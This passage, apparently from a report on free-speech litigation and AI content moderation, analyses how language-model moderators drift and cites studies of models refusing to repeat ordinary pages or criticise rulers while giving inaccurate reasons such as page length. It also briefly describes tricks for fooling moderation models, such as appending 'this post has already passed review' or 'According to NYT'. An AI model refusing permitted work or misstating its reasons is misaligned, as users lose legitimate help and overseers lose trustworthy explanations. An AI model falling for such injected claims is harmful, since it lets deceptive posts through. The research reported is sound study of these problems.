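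The settlements also ended the search for evidence. In the Daily Wire case, the judge had allowed the plaintiffs to gather documents that might have resolved the dispute over the Center's grants. NewsGuard had declared that none of the grant money paid for its ratings of American outlets. The plaintiffs accepted this, but the court never tested their argument that the department was still responsible because it had promoted the company.

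Commentators disagree about the first decree's value. The Washington Post's editorial board praised it as an example that future litigants could "throw back in the government's face", according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. DiResta reports that Public Knowledge, a non-profit group, criticised it on civil liberties grounds, saying it was too narrow and missed where the risk of jawboning now lies. Public Knowledge's view seems more persuasive, given what federal agencies have done since 2025.

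### Power over speech in the name of stopping censorship

Trump signed Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship", on 20 January 2025. He justified it by saying that the previous administration had used "substantial coercive pressure" to make platforms suppress Americans' speech. The order barred federal employees from unconstitutionally abridging that speech and directed the Attorney General to investigate the government's conduct over the previous four years. It remains the government's stated policy, and the Justice Department cites it as the basis for the Daily Wire settlement.

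The order's text restrains only the government. Later measures with a similar aim reach private companies and foreign citizens. Most rely on other legal powers, such as immigration and competition law, so they aren't expansions of the order itself. But they can still be used to test whether officials who fight censorship keep to their original targets any better than officials who fight misinformation.

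The visa restrictions are the clearest case of widening. In May 2025 Rubio announced a visa ban on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". He said foreign officials had taken "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and residents without authority (Raymond 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). That is a reasonable concern, because a foreign regulator who orders an American platform to delete an American's post is using state power over that person's speech.

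By December the visa policy had widened from foreign officials to private employees. According to Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (2026), the State Department said it would deny visas to people who had worked in misinformation research, fact-checking, content moderation or related safety jobs. Techdirt, which strongly opposes the policy, points out that this could exclude someone whose job was keeping images of child sexual abuse offline. The word "complicit" was vague enough to cover both officials and employees, which suggests that "censorship" can be stretched as far as "disinformation".

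On 14 July 2026, Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked the State Department's "censorship" policy in a case brought by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. He found that foreign researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation". He ruled only that the coalition was likely to win, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

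The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has investigated organisations that criticise or rate news outlets. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily halted its investigation of Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025) reports that she found the investigation was driven by "retaliatory animus", not a genuine competition concern. There is still a respectable argument for looking at this industry, since competing advertisers who agree to boycott an outlet may be breaking competition law whatever their motive.

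NewsGuard has also sued the FTC. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) traces the dispute to a poor rating for Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster. NewsGuard objects to an investigation and to the terms on which the FTC settled a merger in the advertising industry. Its complaint about the merger resembles the NRA's about Vullo, since in both cases a regulator allegedly hurt a speaker through its dealings with other companies. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in October 2026 about what harm the FTC had caused. If NewsGuard wins, it will win on a principle The Daily Wire also relied on, that the government may not use third parties to suppress speech.

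An agency can continue its campaign after a court rules against one of its investigations. Techdirt's *andrew ferguson* page, which collects its articles about the FTC's chairman, reports that in May 2026 a court found the FTC's investigation of a transgender health non-profit unconstitutional. The FTC sued the organisation the next month.

Two other disputes are better described as ordinary jawboning than as anti-censorship work. Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, got Meta to remove a group and Apple to remove apps used to share sightings of immigration officers. She said the group and apps put the officers in danger. In April 2026 a court ruled against her on First Amendment grounds. The second dispute involved the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and can ask whether they serve the public interest. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, pressured ABC over the comedian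 Jimmy Kimmel in September 2025, and ABC temporarily took Kimmel's show off the air. The FCC later began an early review of ABC's licences. In November 2026 a federal judge halted the review, finding evidence that Carr had acted at Trump's behest and that the review discouraged protected speech, according to Common Dreams' *Free Speech Advocates Say Ruling Against FCC Carries Lesson for Media Outlets* (2026).

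The executive order did not prevent the pressure in these episodes, even though it applies to every federal official. The Missouri decree would not have prevented it either, because it doesn't bind the Attorney General, the FTC or the FCC. The episodes don't show that the executive order caused the pressure.

The challengers in these cases have done better than the Murthy plaintiffs, probably because the officials acted publicly. Rubio announced his policy, the FTC and the FCC named their targets, and Bondi boasted on Fox News about what she had done. In Murthy, most of the pressure came in private emails and calls. FIRE told a Senate committee that users whose posts disappear "have no way to know" whether an official was involved, and that the government and the platforms rarely want to tell them.

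## How language models moderate and where drift can enter

The court orders and settlements limit what officials may do to platforms, but they don't control how platforms apply their own rules. At Meta, language models now do much of the work human reviewers used to do. Such a model can follow a policy prompt, which is a moderation rule written in ordinary language and given to the model as an instruction. Policy prompts create new ways for a rule to widen in practice while its published text stays the same.

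### One post, four kinds of review

Suppose a burst pipe closes the polling station at Hill Road school for twenty minutes on election day. A resident posts, "Hill Road school is shut, so no voting there today." The resident believes this, but it is false because the station reopens. The platform bans false statements about when, where or how people can vote.

A conventional classifier first gives the Hill Road post a score, say 0.70, for its resemblance to posts that people labelled as violations. If the platform removes posts above 0.95 and ignores posts below 0.40, this one needs another check. Classifiers are still the first step in moderation on TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026).

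The platform then sends the post to a language model with this policy prompt: "Label a post as a violation if it makes a false statement about when, where or how people can vote. Do not label opinions or complaints." OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. According to *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a guide to running it with Mozilla.ai's software, the policy becomes the system message, which takes priority over the text under review. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

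The model can classify the post as being about where people can vote, but it can't determine whether the school is open from the post's words or from what it learned in training. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard got 14% of short factual questions right and 82% wrong without internet access. These were general questions, not moderation cases, but the results suggest that a model needs outside evidence, such as a notice from the election office, before it can apply a rule about falsehood. Scams are often easier to identify because the evidence is in the post or the account. Meta gives the example of a fake shop that used a real company's logo alongside a suspicious web address and unusually low prices.

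OpenAI also tested whether the model could apply several policies at once, which meant judging each text correctly under every policy. The larger version did so for 46.3% of texts, slightly more than the company's GPT-5 reasoning model (43.2%). These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with unrelated errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. A bigger problem for anyone who relies on the model's explanations is that its written reasoning may not reflect the policy it received.

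The platform can also fine-tune the language model, which means training it further on past decisions. Engineers might use 50,000 old posts about voting, each with a human reviewer's final decision. The model learns what reviewers did, including habits that aren't in the rules. If reviewers usually removed reports of closed polling stations without checking, the model will probably call the Hill Road post a violation whether or not the school is open.

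If the model is unsure, the platform can send the post to a person, who can call the election office and find out that voting has resumed. But this works only for posts that reach the model. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its internal reasoning model assesses. If the first classifier had scored the Hill Road post at 0.30, neither the language model nor the person would have seen it.

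### Where platforms use these models

Meta has expanded its use of language models in stages. In January 2025 it announced that they would give a second opinion on some posts (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). By May Meta was also using them to take posts out of reviewers' queues, and it said they outperformed people in some policy areas, according to Keydar and colleagues. Its March 2026 plan would give AI much more of the work.

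Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the company's safeguards for moderation by AI. Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares the model's answers with those of its most experienced reviewers. It deploys the model only if the model consistently does better than existing methods, and staff then monitor the model's accuracy. Users can still appeal, and people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. These checks are sensible, but Meta runs them all itself and doesn't state how accurate a model must be.

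In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. They were to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise's summary of the story, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) overstates the plan by extending it to virtually all decisions on posts and ads. The half is a share of only the cases that would otherwise have gone to people, and automated systems were already deciding many others.

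Meta says its tests show that language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more actual violations. But these are averages, and Meta's statement doesn't break them down by language or subject, so the models could be much better than people at spotting scams in English and worse at recognising satire in Swahili. If Meta used its experienced reviewers as the standard in these tests too, a "mistake" means a disagreement with them.

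One Meta insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and had too little oversight for such a fast rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November, staff told the Guardian that the systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and that wronged users found it harder to reach anyone who could help. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that some teams had half their former staff. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional and repeated the 13% and 10% figures. Both sides have a stake, since the employees' jobs are at risk and Meta reportedly expects to save billions of dollars a year, though it denies that cost is the reason. Both could be right, because a system can improve on average while getting worse for some languages.

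The successes that Meta describes concern login scams, impersonation of celebrities, sexual solicitation, stolen accounts and fake shops, and none involves misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta also planned to use AI to assess whether new product features might spread falsehoods, but that task doesn't involve judging users' posts. Meta does say that AI enforcement will expand "across more policy areas", and its rules still include a section on misinformation.

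The clearest use of language models against misinformation is on X, where AI writers now draft a large share of Community Notes, although people still rate them. According to Bernard, MIT researchers have also used volunteers' ratings to train a model to write notes that people of different persuasions find helpful. There is less evidence about how X uses language models to remove posts. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that X cut much of its trust and safety staff after Elon Musk took over in 2022, but the cuts alone don't show what replaced those staff.

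TikTok said in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI. As Bernard describes the announcement, it didn't limit this to any one subject. The nearest evidence for YouTube comes from another Google product. A Google engineer told a conference that an AI rater vets social media posts for a feature in search results, and that people check its output. The rater's prompt includes clear examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts for each topic. YouTube could use a similar method, but we can't tell from the talk whether it does.

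### Five ways in for drift

Suppose another resident posts, "Two-hour queue at Hill Road. They clearly don't want us voting." The policy prompt exempts complaints, so this post should stay up. Each change in the table could cause it to be removed.

| Change | How the complaint becomes a violation | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a sentence of the prompt | "False" becomes "false or misleading", and the exemption for complaints disappears | Staff who can see the prompt's earlier versions |
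| The platform changes the model | The new model treats "they don't want us voting" as a factual claim | Staff who run both models on the same posts |
| Engineers train the model on old decisions | Reviewers used to remove such complaints under a wider rule | Staff who know which rule applied to each decision |
| Someone adds an instruction above the prompt | "Be extra cautious about elections" overrides the exemption | Whoever controls that instruction |
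| The platform reuses the system for a new subject | A new prompt covers posts that damage trust in elections | Users, if the platform publishes the new rule |

Users would notice that complaints about queues were disappearing, but they would have trouble telling these causes apart. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that even insiders may struggle to tell whether a bad decision came from the prompt's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both.

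Editing a prompt can change a model's moderation decisions even when the meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 2,115 playlist requests that people had typed into a music service and moderators had sorted into categories such as hate and self-harm. They gave the model the same policies written in several styles. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but produced different answers for some requests. Two prompts that each classify about 79 of 100 posts correctly could disagree on as many as 42 if their errors fall on different posts. A platform that tracked only overall accuracy would miss these disagreements.

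The person editing the prompt may also be an engineer with no policy training who is trying to raise a test score. Palla and colleagues worry that platforms will come to prefer rules that models apply well. For example, a model might apply a rule against "false statements about where people can vote" poorly, but do well with one against "statements that a polling station has closed". Switching to the second rule would also cover true reports of closures. The researchers recommend a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change and the reason for it. They admit that logging every punctuation change would be a burden, though their own experiment suggests that punctuation sometimes matters.

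Changing the model can have a similar effect even if the prompt stays the same. According to heise, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reports that Muse Spark scored 89.5% on a test of advanced scientific reasoning, against 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did far better on a difficult health test. Neither test measures moderation, and Meta may have used another version of Gemini. Still, the switch could plausibly improve decisions about medical claims and worsen others. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and an upgrade on 9 July, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. If Meta adopts each new release for moderation, the way a rule is applied could change several times a year while the Community Standards stay the same.

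A model trained on past moderation decisions can learn rules that no longer apply. Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to heise. These are probably better training data than first decisions because someone has looked at the post again, but they cover only cases where a user complained. They can also become outdated when a rule changes. Upholding the removal of a post that called COVID-19 man-made was correct under Meta's rules in March 2021 but would have been wrong that June. Palla and colleagues say that relabelling old examples after such changes is often impractical. Nobody outside Meta knows whether its training data includes decisions made under rules it has dropped. If it does, the models could keep enforcing those rules, and the long-serving reviewers whose jobs Meta is cutting would be best placed to notice.

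Instructions placed above the policy prompt are even harder to see from outside. Neumann and colleagues describe "prompt stacks", in which the model developer's instructions outrank those of the business using the model, which outrank those of ordinary users. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow this kind of ranking. A platform that rents a model may therefore write a careful rule without knowing that a higher-ranked instruction modifies it. Meta's move to Muse Spark removes an outside company from the stack, but an instruction from elsewhere within Meta could still modify a rule without its writers knowing.

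Reusing moderation systems on new subjects may turn out to be the largest risk. The old method unintentionally slowed this, because a classifier needed thousands of newly labelled examples before it could police a new subject. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* needs little of this preparation, and its model card carries the slogan "Bring your own policy". A platform that has built a system for scams could apply it to vaccine claims the same day. That might be an authorised expansion, since platforms write their own rules, but far fewer people would need to be involved and therefore have a chance to object.

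### Rules by the millions

Keydar and colleagues argue that language models change what it means to enforce a rule. Early filters removed posts that contained listed words, so a moderator could point to the word responsible. Later classifiers were harder to explain, but people had still chosen and labelled the examples they learned from. A language model applies patterns it learned from a huge body of text before anyone showed it the platform's policy. Keydar and colleagues call this "rules by the millions". Each learned pattern works like a tiny rule, and a decision combines a vast number of them using weights that nobody can interpret.

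They illustrate this with Google's Gemini. They gave it a short definition of hate speech and a sentence repeating an antisemitic trope about Jewish ownership of the media, then varied the sentence's attribution. Gemini classed the sentence as hate speech when it had no attribution and when it cited Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. When the sentence began "According to NYT", Gemini classed it as not hate speech.

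Each answer is defensible, since a newspaper's report differs from an endorsement. But the definition in the prompt didn't mention sources, so Gemini was applying an unwritten distinction between speakers. The distinction is also easy to exploit, because anyone can type "According to NYT" in front of a claim. Keydar and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as systematic, changing with relevant context and staying stable otherwise, but three answers are too few to establish that.

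Their term is partly a metaphor, since no one can list the millions of rules. Human reviewers also have unwritten habits, and some probably trust The New York Times more than Bannon. But a manager can ask a reviewer about a decision and get some idea of the habit behind it, even if people often misremember their reasons. A model's explanation may have little connection to how it reached its answer.

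The argument matters most for oversight that concentrates on published rules. If a platform's working rule includes patterns inside a model, its Community Standards show only part of what it enforces. Keydar and colleagues recall that Facebook once told the Oversight Board that it didn't matter whether software or a person had removed a post, and that the Board should focus on the outcome. That answer is defensible when the question is whether one post should return, but poor when the Board wants to know why thousands of similar posts have disappeared.

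### Whether a prompt can govern a model

Neumann and colleagues argue that even a well-written policy prompt can't guarantee how a model will behave. The model may misread the rule, a higher-priority instruction may override it, and users may find ways around it, for instance by adding "this post has already passed review" to a false claim. OpenAI's tests show that models don't reliably resist such tricks. When a user's message tried to make gpt-oss-safeguard produce a phrase the system message had forbidden, the larger version passed 73% of the tests and the smaller one 51%. These were chat tests, and OpenAI doesn't recommend the model for chat, but a moderation system also has to read text from people who want to fool it.

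Neumann and colleagues' second objection would apply even to a model that followed prompts perfectly. Under the older arrangement, policy specialists drafted a rule, moderators tried it on difficult cases, and both groups learned from their disagreements. A prompt reduces this process to one text written for a model. The model also can't take responsibility for a decision, so Neumann and colleagues conclude that it should only assist people or supplement their discussions. Meta's plan goes well past that limit, leaving people mainly the most complex and important decisions.

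A written rule doesn't guarantee what human reviewers will do either, so the argument about guarantees is correct but proves less than it seems to. Thousands of contractors in different countries read the same guidelines differently, get tired and leave for other jobs. The important comparison is how often human reviewers and models each depart from the rule, and how easy their departures are to find and fix.

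Dave Willner, a former Facebook executive who later led trust and safety at OpenAI, argues for using language models in moderation. Retraining outsourced reviewers after a policy change could take months, whereas a platform can test a new prompt at once. According to Bernard, Willner compares the old way of writing policy to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". He now runs a start-up that sells this kind of moderation, so he isn't neutral, but the practical advantage is real.

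Suppose the platform discovers that it has been removing complaints about queues at Hill Road and elsewhere. With human reviewers, it would have to rewrite the guidance, retrain everyone and hope that they all understood. With a language model, it could add the missing sentence back to the prompt, run the corrected prompt on last month's removals and restore the posts that pass. It could also run a replay test, which applies the old and new prompts to the same posts to see which decisions changed. It couldn't run that test with the reviewers of 2021, because they have moved on and would remember some of the posts.

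The same speed makes errors spread faster. A reviewer who misunderstands a rule might wrongly remove a few dozen posts in a day before a colleague notices, while a faulty prompt can affect every post the model processes. Disagreement among reviewers also warns the platform that a rule is unclear, and that warning is lost when a single model applies one reading everywhere. The platform can rerun old decisions only if it has saved the earlier prompt and the supplier still offers the earlier model.

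## What tests show about language models as moderators

Meta reports that its language models make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but an overall figure like that can improve while the models get much worse at one subject. Suppose a platform's model judges a million posts a day and gets 5% of them wrong. If 1% of the posts are about vaccines and the model has the same error rate on them, it makes 500 mistakes a day about vaccines. If an update then doubles the error rate on vaccine posts to 10%, the model makes 1,000 such mistakes a day, but its overall error rate rises only from 5% to 5.05%.

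An auditor who checked 10,000 random posts would expect to find 505 mistakes instead of 500, and chance alone can easily shift that count by 20. If the update also cut the error rate on every other subject from 5% to 4.9%, the platform could truthfully say that the model had become more accurate. An error rate also doesn't show how many mistakes are wrongful removals and how many are posts wrongly left up. If the extra 500 mistakes are all wrongful removals, the rule on vaccines has widened in practice, but if they are a mix of both kinds, the model has only become less reliable.

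Outsiders can't run experiments on Meta's own moderation system, so researchers have studied public models instead, often on tasks that only resemble moderation.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The finding that moderation software can be arbitrary goes back to *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained the same classifier for toxic speech 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions that did about as well as a leading public model. On 34.2% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 disagreed.

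Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases, which overstates the problem. The 34.2% counts texts on which at least one version differed from the rest, so it depends partly on how many versions they trained. An average pair disagreed on only 8.3% of texts, and where there was any disagreement, the typical split was 86% to 14%, far from the even odds of a coin flip. Still, a platform normally runs one version, and a user whose post is removed can't know whether most of the others would have left it up. The versions also disagreed on some sentences on which every human annotator had agreed.

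These were small classifiers, not models that read a policy prompt, but platforms face a similar problem when they replace one language model with another. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, cites a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. By that rule, replacing a model that is wrong 5% of the time with an equally accurate one would change about 50,000 of a million decisions without changing the platform's accuracy figure.

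The real number could be lower. On the dataset used for training, Gomez and colleagues found that pairs of models disagreed on 6.8% of texts, although the public model they used as a benchmark was wrong on about 17%. The paired models probably made many of the same mistakes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studied software for predicting reoffending, likewise concludes that disagreement may be far milder than worst-case measures suggest. It adds that institutions could resolve ambiguous cases in favour of the person affected. For a platform, that would mean leaving disputed posts up.

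Disagreement between models can be drift only if it follows a pattern, because random disagreement has no direction. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's moderation policy to two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and compared their verdicts. Gemma often labelled posts as rude when Qwen labelled them safe, while Qwen often applied the "porn" label to adult content that Gemma put in a milder category. A platform that switched from Qwen to Gemma might therefore start labelling more posts as rude without changing its policy.

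### How other posts in the prompt change a verdict

A platform can save money by putting many posts into one prompt and asking for a verdict on each. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether this affects the verdicts. Xie and Alanwar gave five small open models 2,000 items for each of three tasks, in groups of 25, then shuffled the same items into new groups. The tasks were judging harm in social media comments, marking short exam answers and rating reviews.

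On the comments and exam answers, regrouping changed 11–22% of the five small models' decisions. The effect of rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels was at least 6.5 percentage points smaller. A standard measure of agreement with human labels barely changed. Four larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions. On star ratings, where the right answer is usually obvious, the small models changed fewer than 4%.

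Grouping also shifted verdicts in a consistent way. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, the majority verdict from fifteen random groups still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases. Grouping is therefore another possible source of drift, since a platform that starts grouping posts to cut costs may apply its rules differently even if the prompt and model stay the same. Judging ambiguous posts one at a time, as Xie and Alanwar recommend, would avoid the problem, and storing the shared instructions for reuse would recover most of the savings.

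A language model's earlier verdicts can affect its later ones. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three commercial models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency. Moderators make similar accept-or-reject decisions, though about posts rather than research proposals.

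A wider mandate probably matters most for borderline posts, which models already handle poorly. *The Gray Area* (2026) compared the predictions of Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, with decisions by Reddit's volunteer moderators. The model matched the moderators better on community-specific topics, perhaps because its prompt included the community's description and rules. It had no such advantage on borderline behaviour such as subtle trolling.

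### When violations become rare

Levari and colleagues found that people widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer. A language model that judges each post in a separate prompt can't do this in the way the students in their study did, because it keeps no memory of earlier posts. The model should therefore be more stable than a human reviewer in this respect.

The advantage is less certain when several posts share a prompt. If violations are rare, nearly every post follows one that the model has just accepted. Li and Ding found that models were slightly more likely to reject a grant proposal right after accepting another. If the same is true of posts, models would widen the category much as the students did, but other evidence suggests the opposite.

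Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences into long lists and asked three small models to pick out the harmful ones. They varied the harmful share, mostly between 5% and 50%. When harmful sentences were rarer, Llama 3 missed a larger proportion of them rather than stretching its definition of harm to include more sentences. When it judged sentences one at a time, it flagged far too many. In one dataset, 11% of the sentences were toxic, but Llama 3 flagged 37%, and more than two-thirds of those flags were wrong.

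When sentences were presented in lists, the share that Llama 3 flagged came closer to the true share. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate roughly how many sentences are harmful, but doesn't give it enough information to identify them. Their experiment varied the mix of harmful and harmless sentences between prompts, not over time, and didn't track whether the same ambiguous sentence got a different verdict as the mix changed. Albrecht and Spektor changed the mix of categories over time and found that their network came to favour the common category, but the network had only one memory unit.

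Nobody seems to have run a version of Levari's experiment on a large language model. Even if such a test found no effect, a model trained on human reviewers' decisions could still learn the effect found in people.

### Refusals that change over time

AI Watchman is the closest thing to a public record of how models change. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built it to repeat the same test every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, such as gun policy and the death penalty, and kept the text of each page fixed. They told GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to "repeat after me" and pasted in the page, testing DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that flags content such as violent, sexual or hateful text.

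Between July and September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and the moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less than its predecessors, and Dai and colleagues think these results confirm it.

Almost all of the gap between the two models' refusal rates comes from refusals that cited the length of the page. GPT-4.1 gave that reason in 69.8% of its refusals and GPT-5 in 5.2%. Without those refusals, each model refused a little over 1% of pages. Length may not have been the real reason, because GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated longer pages more than 380 times. GPT-5 also sometimes offered a summary or cut out sensitive passages instead of openly refusing. The refusal rates don't count those replies, so GPT-5 may not have been more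 permissive than GPT-4.1, even though it refused less often.

Changes within a single model are more relevant to drift. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in the second half of August 2025, during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza. GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages on abortion to refusing 20% of them by 2 September, the day before Texas legislators passed a bill that let people sue distributors of abortion pills. These percentages come from few pages. The Israel topic had at most ten, so four extra refusals would account for the rise, and the increase on abortion came from two pages.

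Chatbots also vary from one attempt to the next, so Dai and colleagues followed up on abortion by repeating some requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 had never refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular runs, but this time it refused 75 times out of 100. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. If the chance of refusal had been that high all summer, GPT-4.1 would probably have refused the page earlier, so something seems to have changed. The cause is unknown. OpenAI announced no new policy on abortion, and Dai and colleagues describe the link to Texas as speculation.

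A chatbot's refusal is only indirect evidence about platform moderation. A chatbot follows its developer's rules about what to write, while a moderator applies a platform's rules to other people's posts. A model might refuse to repeat the doses on a page about abortion pills, yet correctly find that a platform allows a post containing them. But both jobs can use the same model, so an update that makes it more restrictive in one could make it more restrictive in the other. AI Watchman can't show how often that happens.

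The moderation endpoint is closer to what platforms do, because it classifies text that somebody else wrote. Violence accounted for 81.5% of its flags. It flagged an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and many pages about television police dramas. OpenAI says it doesn't consider neutral descriptions of violence undesirable, so the classifier seems to apply the category more broadly than the company intended.

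### Recent events

False claims often concern events that happened after a model's training ended. GPT-5 refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on the term "tech bro", citing recent claims about real people that it couldn't verify. That would be a sensible reason to send a post to a human moderator. But GPT-5 repeated many other pages about events after its training ended, so a platform couldn't rely on it to detect when its information was out of date.

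Giving a model new information may not change its verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested models that judge whether text is safe, and found that most kept most of their verdicts when given additional context. They changed their verdicts more often on unfamiliar material. If the same is true of judgements about falsehood, a notice from the election office might change a model's verdict on a new kind of rumour, but not on one that resembles thousands of old hoaxes. This resistance to new context protects against some accidental drift, but it could also keep a model enforcing a view that the platform has dropped.

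### Languages and groups

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues put 1,118 sensitive questions and statements to 15 models in 13 languages, through connections in 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 replies. The models gave evasive, partial or misleading replies 14.3% of the time in German and 24.9% of the time in Zulu. The user's apparent location also affected the replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash held back on German political statements at a rate about 74% higher when the connection came from India than from Brazil.

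Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models may have had too little Zulu text to learn from, or that developers may have deliberately treated the languages differently. The first explanation seems more likely. These results also concern chatbots, not moderators. A model that understands Zulu poorly could remove too many posts or too few, so the results don't predict which way a moderator would err. If few of a platform's posts are in Zulu, errors on those posts would barely show in the platform's average error rate.

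Errors can also affect some groups more than others within a language. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier research in which moderation systems removed too much speech by some groups because of their dialects. In their own experiment, the verdict depended on the random seed for about 35% of texts about LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of texts about women or men. Such a gap is uneven enforcement, and would count as drift only if it grew from one model to the next.

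### Criticism of governments

Political slant can be hard to infer from refusals. Dai and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 refused more pages about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, but most of its refusals cited length, so this may only mean that the Biden pages were long. DeepSeek showed a clear slant, refusing about 31% of pages on subjects sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek once wrote instead that the island was an "inalienable part of China".

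The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) reports a broader test of government influence. In March 2026, the Board gave seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether there were good reasons to protest against a leader. The last two asked for a justification of violence against an authority and a satirical poem about such violence.

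The Board's requests targeted leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent each request five times, in English and from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 replies.

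On average, the models refused to write criticism in 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board gave separate figures for most of the models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
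| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The models refused requests for opinions equally often for both groups (41%), and nearly always refused the requests involving violence. Their higher refusal rate for repressive countries appeared when users wanted to criticise the rulers, not across every kind of request.

The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write four of five flyers against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and in one reply it cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

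The Oversight Board says it can't tell what caused the gap. Models may have learned it from their training data, in which criticism of some rulers is scarce or comes with warnings about arrest. Later training to make models cautious may also have caused it, or a company may have restricted its model deliberately. Different causes could apply to different models. Google made both Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing, and Gemini 3 Pro, so a single company-wide policy probably doesn't explain Google's results.

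National law doesn't fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan and none against Xi Jinping, although Turkey and China both punish such criticism. With only five places in each group, the gap between the groups could partly reflect another difference, such as how dangerous protest there sounds in the models' training data.

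The test also covers a single month, so it can't show whether the models were becoming more restrictive. Meta now moderates with Muse Spark, which the Board didn't test. Like AI Watchman, the Board tested what models would write, not which posts they would remove.

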